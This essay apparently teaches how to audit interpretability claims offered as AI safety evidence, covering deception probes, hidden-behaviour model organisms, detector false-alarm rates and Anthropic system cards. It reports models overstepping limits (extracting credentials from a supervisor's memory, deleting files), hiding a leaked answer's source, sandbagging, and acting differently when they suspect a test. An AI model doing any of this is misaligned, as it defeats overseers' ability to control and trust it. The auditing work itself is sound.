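
### Write down the claim and its kind

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

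| Kind of claim | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | This layer's activations predict refusal | Whether the layer produces the refusal |
| Effect of a change | Changing these activations changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new prompts |
| What would have happened | On this prompt, where the model wrongly complied, a different activation would have made it refuse | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

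Researchers can test what a network would have done without a certain layer by ablating that layer and rerunning the network on the same prompt. The result depends on what they hold fixed, because later layers can compensate for the ablated one. Anyone who claims that the model would have failed without the layer therefore has to state whether the later layers were free to compensate.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the claims under human oversight, and 53.5% of them could be read as stronger than the method supported. In a typical case, a paper showed that patching some components changed the output and then called them "the circuit", which implies that there could be no other.

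The exact percentage is uncertain. It fell to 47% when Joshi and colleagues excused conventional phrases, and to 41.9% when the same model regraded the claims with a single fixed prompt. A paper that qualified its claim in a later section still counted as overstating it. Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to treat the figure as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

Their grading guide treats "encodes" as a sign of the strongest kind of claim, but their checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a correlation. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by rewriting the claim as a measurement that includes its limits. For example, "The model encodes deception" might become "a linear probe on layer 20 correctly classified 88% of 1,000 new transcripts from this model, all of them customer-service chats".

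### List the premises and say what would refute them

Suppose that a developer has trained this probe and wants to use it to monitor a model for deception. (The developer, the probe and its figures are invented.) The plan needs at least five premises:

| Premise | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The probe reads something the network learned in training | Probes on random copies of the network do about as well |
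| It tracks deception and not disobedience | It scores a lie as honest when the model lies on instruction |
| It recognises kinds of deception that were not in its training data | It misses a new kind that researchers planted |
| Reading activations adds something | A model that reads only the transcript does as well |
| False alarms are rare enough | Reviewers of ordinary traffic find almost no real cases among the flags |

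The premise that the probe is accurate on its own test data is the least useful to examine, because the developer already has evidence for it. A good way to find the other premises is to imagine that the measurement is right but the claim is wrong, and ask how that could happen.

The developer should choose the pass marks before seeing any results, because a gap of five points is easy to explain away afterwards. The most demanding tests use new kinds of cases. Lee and colleagues extend their example of a translation model whose data contain only male doctors. A researcher who found that the model's internal features for "doctor" and "male" overlapped could predict that it would mistranslate sentences about women doctors, which the data don't include. If the model translated those sentences correctly, that would count against the interpretation.

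### Run a random baseline

The dead salmon seemed to respond to human emotion because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. A researcher who tests 1,000 irrelevant measurements at the usual 5% level should expect about 50 false discoveries.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with a language model. It ran 300 film reviews through a BERT with random weights and tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the reviewers' opinions. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level. The standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove most such findings, but it would not solve the problem for probes, which can predict better than chance even on a random network.

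The remedy is to compare the probe's accuracy with that of probes trained on random networks, instead of with guessing. In the invented example, half of the transcripts are deceptive, so guessing would score 50% and the probe's 88% looks like a gain of 38 points. The developer makes 20 copies of the network with random weights and trains a new probe on each, and these probes average 71%. The gain from the network's training is therefore 17 points.

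To check that the gain isn't luck, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a simple test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 21 networks. Its chance of coming first would be 1/21, or 0.048, which is the smallest p-value that 20 random networks can give. The spread of the random scores matters as well as their average. If two of the 20 random networks had reached 88%, p would be 3/21, or 0.14.

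The paper notes that 20 random networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. That is true for a single test, but researchers often probe every layer. With 12 layers, the simplest correction for multiple tests lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, and the developer would need at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass. Comparing the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random one needs fewer random networks, because it is a single test.

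Some findings hold up in this comparison. The paper's December 2025 version used 20 random networks per test. Probes for parts of speech did better than guessing in every layer of BERT, but they beat the random networks only in the middle layers. Probes for the latitude and longitude of places beat the random networks in the final layers of a small Pythia model.

The developer also has to decide what to randomize:

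- **All the weights.** This shows whether the result depends on training at all, as the 2018 tests did for saliency maps.
- **Everything except the word embeddings.** This shows whether the later layers add anything to what the embeddings already contain. The test with places used this version.
- **The labels.** Shuffling them shows how well the probe can do by fitting noise.
- **The axes.** A random rotation of the activations scrambles the individual neurons but keeps all the information. It suits claims about single neurons. It is useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its own weights to match and score the same as before.

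Most of these baselines are cheap even for large models, because nobody has to retrain the network.

### Ask questions that separate the rival explanations

A result that beats the random baseline may still not be identifiable, meaning that more than one explanation fits the data, and collecting more data of the same kind won't help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two versions of this problem. Probes, saliency maps and SAEs allow so many possible explanations that more than one fits the data, so researchers should restrict what counts as an explanation. With ablation and circuit searches, the network itself may contain several routes to the same output, so researchers need to ask more varied questions.

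The calculation max(A, B), with A = B = 1, is an example of the second version, since either component alone gives the right output. Removing one component at a time separates the explanations:

| Explanation | Output without A | Output without B |
|---|---|---|
| A alone produces the output | 0 | 1 |
| B alone produces the output | 1 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 |
| What the network does | 1 | 1 |

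The paper shows that such removals settle a similar case with two routes. But in a large network, a backup route may be active only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it. An auditor who can't separate two explanations should report both.

The paper calls non-identifiability the common root of the field's failures. That explanation fits the circuits and SAEs better than it fits the paper's opening example, the random BERT, whose findings the paper itself traces to two other problems: a missing correction for multiple comparisons and a measurement of something other than what the claim describes. An auditor should check for all three problems and not assume that solving one will solve the others.

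### Test the method on a planted answer

Researchers also need to know whether a method finds something that is there, so they can test it on something they put there themselves. They can use artificial data, like the data with 3,200 known features on which Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs. They can also use a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such test so far. The researchers gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing a model with that behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

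An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if at least one guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the audit 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
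| Chat, plus conversations in which the model writes the user's turn, set up by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus openings that the model must use for its reply, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The interpretability tools, which included SAEs, activation oracles and steering, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models that had received the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, which had learned its behaviours from conversations and then received this stronger training, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest group would overestimate how well it works.

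Some tools produced the right evidence without helping the investigator. In a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) showed features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. An auditor should therefore test the whole process, including whoever interprets the output.

Smaller exercises have also had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in one earlier game, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator succeeded on the same model 13% of the time, partly because it kept pursuing its first ideas. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%.

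These success rates don't count false accusations. An investigator in *AuditBench* could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, but in a real audit each would send someone after a false lead. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set stricter rules for detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. To win outright, the investigating team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every model that sandbagged and at most 50% to every model that didn't. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that the referee could follow. Sheshadri and colleagues note that access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbaggers.

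*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each model that has a planted behaviour with a matched control. It trains a small share of each model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour and compares how quickly the two models learn it. The model with the planted behaviour learned faster for all five behaviours tested, including sycophancy and avoiding shutdown. But the difference depended on the share of parameters trained, so an auditor would have to choose that share in advance. The method also requires examples of the behaviour, so someone must already suspect it.

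### Planted behaviours may be too easy to find

Planting a behaviour in a model can leave traces that a natural behaviour would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 model organisms with those of the original models on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference often revealed what the training was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only ask questions, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

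The traces probably appeared because all the training examples shared a subject. Mixing in ordinary text mostly removed them, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have the same weakness.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes two measurements that an auditor can ask for. A classifier that tries to tell the written reasoning of the model with the planted behaviour from the original model's should be no more than 50% accurate, and the difference between the two models' activations should not point to words related to that behaviour. Using these measurements as a standard assumes that a naturally misbehaving model would resemble the original just as closely, and nobody knows whether it would.

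Tests on planted behaviours are more informative when a tool fails than when it succeeds. If a tool can't find a behaviour that researchers planted, there is little reason to expect it to find a subtler one that arose by itself. If it succeeds, it may have detected traces of the planting process, which would be absent from a behaviour that arose by itself.

### Compare with the simplest rival

In one group of *AuditBench* models, the investigator discovered a hidden hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with an SAE, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. Activation oracles led to 14 successes, and prompting with a helper model led to 15, so the SAE looks like a clear success only if chat is the sole comparison.

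Simple methods can be hard to beat. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compared ways to recognise AI agents that an attacker has taken over. When 2% of the agents were under attack, the only detector whose alerts were right more than half the time used TF-IDF, a decades-old way of weighting the words in a text by how distinctive they are.

A comparison between methods is fair only if each gets equal help. In *AuditBench*, the prompting tools beat chat only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them. Without the helper, they scored about 35%, the same as chat. Most of the interpretability tools worked from 50 fixed, generic prompts, so part of their deficit may come from the prompts rather than from reading activations. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more work on the tools to improve the results.

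An auditor should check which cases each method catches as well as how many, because a method that does worse on average can still be useful if it succeeds where another fails. In *AuditBench*, giving the investigator transcripts prepared by another auditing program lowered its overall success rate to 30.9%. But with those transcripts, it recognised models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone.

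### Repeat the analysis with different choices

A result that appears under only one set of choices may be a product of those choices. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues suggest varying the wording of the prompts, the random seed and the kind of ablation. For a probe, the developer can also draw new samples from saved activations, which takes almost no compute.

Changes in the data usually matter most. Lee and colleagues cite an SAE that found a "refusal" feature in a model's activations on chat conversations, but the finding did not carry over to ordinary web text. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* describes a detector that should have caught 80% of attacks at its alarm threshold but caught 68.2% on the test data.

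Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None met all three standards. Attention maps met none, and probes received a clear yes only for reproducibility. That rating is fair if it means that a second probe trained on the same data reaches a similar accuracy, but the deception probes showed that a probe can still fail on new data. Anyone who calls a result reproducible should therefore state what changed between the runs and report the full range of results.

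### Match the evidence to the cost of error

How much evidence a claim needs depends on how the claim will be used. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations because such work is meant to find ideas to test later. A monitor that developers rely on to catch deception needs much more evidence, and the first step is to calculate how often its alarms would be right.

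Suppose that a detector catches 95% of deceptive transcripts and flags 1% of honest ones, and that 1 transcript in 10,000 is deceptive. (These figures are invented too.) In a million transcripts, the developer would see:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags (0.94%) are correct. If 1 transcript in 100 were deceptive, about 49% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Its AUC would be the same in both cases, because AUC doesn't depend on how common deception is.

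Real detectors have a similar problem. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built a probe that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1% on unrelated chats. They judged this insufficient as a robust defence. One detector of hijacked agents had an AUC of 0.879, but when 2% of agents were under attack, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were under attack, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. The false alarm rate also depends on which honest cases are in the data, since these detectors raised more false alarms on cases chosen to resemble attacks.

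The catch rate can also vary with the kind of deception. In *AgentDecept*, it was 56.8% when the target was falsified information alone and 35.9% when the target also included concealment and evasive answers, with false alarms on 2% of harmless turns in both cases.

Whether it is good enough for 0.94% of flags to be correct depends on what happens after a flag. In the invented example, reviewers would read about 106 flagged transcripts for each real case. At ten minutes each, that is almost 18 hours of work, which a developer might consider worthwhile to catch sabotage. The same detector would be unacceptable if every flag automatically ended a customer's session. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about fake audio and video, makes the same point and recommends calculating the share of correct flags for a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests checking only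 high-value decisions, where attacks are more common.

A second detector could check the flagged transcripts. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain, so 47% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two probes that read the same activations will often be wrong about the same transcripts, so independence is another hidden assumption to test.

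The size of the test limits what a developer can claim. If a detector raises no false alarms on n honest transcripts, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For half of the flags in the example to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. Showing that takes more than 31,000 honest transcripts with no false alarms. Likewise, to show that the detector misses fewer than 1% of deceptive transcripts, the developer has to test it on about 300 of them and it has to catch them all. Those transcripts must also resemble the deception that the developer is worried about.

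The last condition is the hardest to meet, because each check rules out only an alternative that somebody thought of. A claim can therefore pass every check and still be false. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. Nobody would discover the difference without a magnet. The invented probe might respond to signs of hesitation that accompany every lie in the training data, the planted models and the test set, and then miss a model that lies without hesitating. If a mistake would be irreversible, the developer should also have safeguards that work even if the probe is wrong.

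## An audit applied to interpretability evidence in system cards

Developers already publish interpretability results as safety evidence, mainly in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, tests and risks at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, has more than 30 pages on the model's internals. Anthropic used probes, SAE features, steering and an activation verbalizer to study why the model sometimes took reckless actions and whether it recognised when it was being tested.

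One qualification applies to every claim in those pages. Anthropic ran the analyses on various early versions of the model and warns that their behaviour may not fully represent the final version's. Four of the findings also come with very different checks:

| Check | Recognising tests | "Risky code" feature | Emotion directions | Found answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on the model | Yes | Yes, figures for one episode | Yes | No |
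| Control directions | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | No intervention |
| Second interpretability method | Yes, but it agreed only weakly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comparison with ordinary cases | Yes, coding sessions | No | Yes, similar sessions without damage | No |
| Comparison with a reader of the text alone | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### How often does the model suspect a test?

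In Anthropic's automated audits, another AI model puts Claude through invented scenarios. Anthropic removed the scenarios that openly mentioned testing, applied the verbalizer just before each of Claude's replies, and had a language model grade the verbalizer's descriptions. In 7.6% of turns, the descriptions contained signs that Claude suspected a test, and in most of those turns Claude had not written that it suspected one. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

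Astral Codex Ten gives the rate as 8–17% and attributes it to a linear probe, but the percentages came from the verbalizer. Anthropic did build a probe, but it was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. Anthropic then presented four examples that both methods had flagged, and said the agreement increased its confidence in them. But some agreement would occur by chance. If the verbalizer flags 7.6% of turns and an unrelated probe flags its top 5%, they will both flag about 38 of the same turns in every 10,000.

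The main hidden assumption is that the verbalizer detects Claude's suspicion rather than inferring it from the scenario. In one of the four examples, Claude plays a shopping assistant for a darknet market and a user asks it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The verbalizer described a "safety evaluation context", but anyone might have guessed that from reading the conversation.

As a control, Anthropic ran the verbalizer on 465 real coding sessions. The verbalizer reported suspicion of a test in only seven of about 2,700 turns, so it does not report suspicion indiscriminately. But coding sessions rarely include dangerous requests, such as requests for uranium, and Anthropic acknowledges that false readings might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. A better control would use real and staged conversations on similar subjects and compare the verbalizer with a model given only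 the text.

The rate also depends on whether turns or conversations are counted. Some unwritten suspicion appeared in 28.7% of conversations. This figure is more useful for judging a test, since suspicion on one turn could affect everything Claude does afterwards.

### Suppressing the suspicion

Anthropic tested whether suspicion changes Claude's behaviour by subtracting three directions from the activations and rerunning the audits. The directions represented recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The controls were directions from unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving versus leaving.

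Claude then mentioned testing less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. The largest change was greater cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it. No conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The control directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects, so the result isn't just due to disturbing the activations.

We need two further assumptions to estimate from this experiment how Claude behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. One is that the subtraction removed all the suspicion. Astral Codex Ten objects that it could have removed 1% or 100%. Claude mentioned testing less often in writing, but most of the suspicion was unwritten, and Anthropic doesn't report rerunning the verbalizer to see how much remained.

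Suppose misbehaviour rose from 2% to 3% (invented figures). If the subtraction removed all the suspicion, the rate without suspicion would be 3%. If it removed only a quarter of it, and the effect grows in proportion, the rate would be 2 + 4 × 1 = 6%.

The other assumption is that the subtraction removed nothing else. The subtraction may also have made Claude less wary of users in general, which would explain why cooperation with misuse changed most. Nanda and colleagues raised a similar possibility about the direction Anthropic subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Astral Codex Ten adds that Anthropic did not report whether Claude became less capable. Anthropic chose a subtraction strength that produced almost no garbled or strange output, but this rules out only obvious damage.

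Anthropic points out that even under suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. If the older models also behave better when they suspect a test, the comparison favours them, so the result is mildly reassuring about Mythos Preview. It does not show how much any of the three models would misbehave if it did not suspect a test.

The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, published in November, covers more behaviour but apparently provides less information about its cause. (The two are the same model with different safeguards.) *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the system card's method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit conversation, and a judge model scored the evidence that Claude suspected a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the interpretability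 readings connected the suspicion to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These rates aren't comparable with the 7.6% in April, because the method, unit and threshold differ.

Anthropic defines the measure as treating the situation as a test and letting that "shape a substantive choice". This is a causal claim, but the judge infers it from readings, without changing anything in the model. Joshi and colleagues found that this kind of wording is stronger than the method supports. The main criticism from cheema is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

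Researchers can measure part of that effect without looking inside the model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes giving models a task that tempts them to cheat, then adding a sentence telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The added sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also measures the effect of telling a model about a test, which may differ from the effect of a suspicion the model forms by itself.

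### The "risky code" feature

In one episode, an early version of Mythos Preview had to fix a bug and submit a signed code change, but it lacked the signing credentials. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

During the search, SAE features for security risks and unsafe code were active, and the verbalizer's descriptions included the word "risky". Anthropic concluded that the model represented its actions as possibly unsafe, but found no clear evidence that the model knew they were wrong. This conclusion is careful and two methods support it, but someone reading only the text might have reached it too, since extracting secrets from a running program's memory is plainly risky.

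A developer might hope to prevent such searches by suppressing these features. Anthropic reports that when researchers suppressed one of them, labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model searched for credentials less and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it, the model also searched less, because it often refused to continue. The suppression result contradicts the account in Astral Codex Ten, which says the model became more aggressive because it could no longer think "This is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it."

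The label could be correct and still fit several different effects:

| What the feature does | If researchers suppress it | If researchers amplify it |
|---|---|---|
| Brings the risky action to mind | Fewer risky actions | More |
| Makes the model cautious | More risky actions | Fewer |
| Both, with caution winning at high strength | Fewer risky actions | More at first, then fewer |

Astral Codex Ten's account matches the second row. Anthropic favours the third and says that misbehaviour did rise at moderate strength in some other settings before refusals took over, but it gives no figures for them. In the credential episode, the feature may already have been strong enough that any increase led to refusal. Nobody could have chosen between these rows from the feature's label or the examples that activate it.

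As further support, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with its emotion directions. The ten most similar were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.01, so 0.13 is probably not chance. The link is still weak, because each of these directions accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length (0.13² = 0.017). Comparing the emotion directions with features for unrelated subjects would show whether 0.13 is unusual.

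Anthropic tested a range of steering strengths and counted refusals separately, and so discovered that the two kinds of steering worked differently. It does not report steering with a random direction of the same strength. The finding supports a claim about one feature in one episode, and it may not last even for the same model, because Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training. A developer who wanted to suppress a feature as a safeguard would have to retest it on the final version across many situations.

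### Emotion directions and destructive actions

Early versions also sometimes took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which this happened, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue each one many times while steering it.

Steering with directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did directions for personality traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Even without steering, positive emotion directions were more active before destructive actions than before the model paused to think in otherwise similar sessions.

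This is the best supported of the four findings, because the steering and the readings agree across many sessions. The main gap is that Anthropic tested "a large panel" of candidate directions and reports three groups with reliable effects, but doesn't report how many candidates it tried, so some may have passed by luck. Chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern, in which positive and negative emotions have opposite effects, but it could exaggerate the size of the effects. Retesting the chosen directions in new sessions and comparing them with random directions would give a better estimate.

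The names of the directions are less certain than their effects. Anthropic derived the emotion directions from stories about characters who feel each emotion. It called the result "somewhat unexpected" and afterwards suggested that negative emotions make the model stop and think, much as they make people ruminate. Researchers could test this by forcing the model to deliberate first. If positive directions cause damage by reducing deliberation, they should then do little harm. If they still do harm, "relaxed" may be just a name for a direction that makes the model less careful.

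The finding is also a reason not to steer a model towards calm at all times. Astral Codex Ten describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which steering with a "calm" direction made Claude more likely to accept a planned downgrade than to blackmail the employee responsible. Similar directions therefore seemed to make one model safer in one situation and another model more dangerous in a different one.

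### The model that found the answer

The last case concerns a task whose answer was stored in a database, in records that the instructions put off limits. The model wrote an overly broad search while fixing another problem, and the search returned the answer. It submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from. It also widened the range of uncertainty around the number, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

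The verbalizer described the model as avoiding suspicion and "maintaining plausible deniability", and SAE features for cheating and strategic manipulation were active. The model had written part of this reasoning itself, so a verbalizer could have inferred the rest from the text, although Astral Codex Ten stresses that these thoughts came directly from the activations and not from written reasoning. Li and colleagues found that some earlier verbalizers did no better than a model that read only the text. Anthropic's verbalizer was also a retrained earlier version of Mythos Preview, and Astral Codex Ten sees an obvious weakness in asking a copy of a model whether the original is plotting.

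Even without interpretability, there is strong evidence of a cover-up: the instructions, the leaked number, the model's silence about that number, and its own remark about the range. The verbalizer's account fits this evidence, but Anthropic did not run an intervention to test whether the suspicion described in that account influenced the answer.

Anthropic's claim about how the episode began relies more on interpretability. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the broad search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the leak was accidental. This assumes that the SAE would have detected an intention to cheat. But the SAE covered only one layer, and SAEs can miss rare features or split exceptions off into separate features.

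Anthropic interpreted a similar absence differently in another episode, in which the model deleted a test file that its change had broken. The verbalizer's output mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens, but no SAE feature for grading was active. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the SAE was too small to have learned one. That may be right, but the same limitation would weaken the conclusion that the leak was an accident. The SAE could justify that conclusion only if Anthropic had shown that it detects planned cheating in cases where researchers already know the model intended to cheat.

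### What weight did the evidence have?

Interpretability evidence does not appear to have determined the release decision. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because tests showed it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic separately judged the risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and referred readers to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the full argument.

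The alignment assessment in the April card relies mainly on behavioural evidence, including reports from trial use, monitoring, and about 2,300 automated investigations of each model. The work on internals mostly explains particular episodes or checks whether the behavioural tests are trustworthy. Anthropic doesn't say how much weight it gave each kind of evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows where such evidence fits. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, one of which is that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely. The report gives four arguments for this claim, based on the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, and how Anthropic trained the models in question. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

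Observed behaviour seems to have had more influence when the rating changed. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any formal weighing takes place and calls such risk judgements "a function of vibes". He still thinks most of them turn out well, and he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low.

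### Better than nothing, or falsely reassuring?

Imperfect internal evidence is most worth using when behaviour is hard to trust. If detecting a test makes a model cheat less, more tests of the same kind won't reveal how it behaves elsewhere. A model's answers can also mislead graders. In peralice's experiments, Fable 5.2's answers sounded so honest that the cheating flags at first looked like grading errors, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions.

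Internal readings can at least help a developer decide where to look. The verbalizer detected especially high rates of unwritten suspicion in scenarios about shutdown, high-stakes autonomy and the discovery of unethical information, which suggests that these tests most need to be more realistic. Anthropic also searched training records for unusually strong activations of features linked to deception, cheating and distress, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. In one record, a feature for guilt was active while the model emptied some files it had no tool to delete. The tool was missing because of a bug in the training task, and rewarding the workaround could have taught the model to ignore restrictions.

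Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems found this way. It never trained the model directly on the feature readings, which avoids training the model to evade detection. But Anthropic doesn't report what share of the leads were useful, or how many known problems the search missed. The threshold was the top 1% for each feature, so a search with 50 independent features would flag about 39% of ordinary records (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) before any filtering.

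A developer that treats weak or missing signals as evidence of safety risks false reassurance. Suppressing suspicion had a modest effect, and a reader could conclude that suspicion matters no more than that, although nobody knows how much of it the researchers removed. Qualifications can also be lost in summaries. In its June summary for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". This wording is stronger than Anthropic's careful April conclusion about the credential search, although the June analysis may have had better evidence.

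Outsiders have little chance to correct such errors, because they have no access to the models' activations or the tools that Anthropic trained on them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared the June card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google. It found that some headline results depend on internal or proprietary testing methods. Anthropic could let outsiders check part of this evidence without releasing a model, by publishing the audit conversations alongside the verbalizer's descriptions. Anyone could then test how many of those descriptions a person would have produced from reading the conversations alone.
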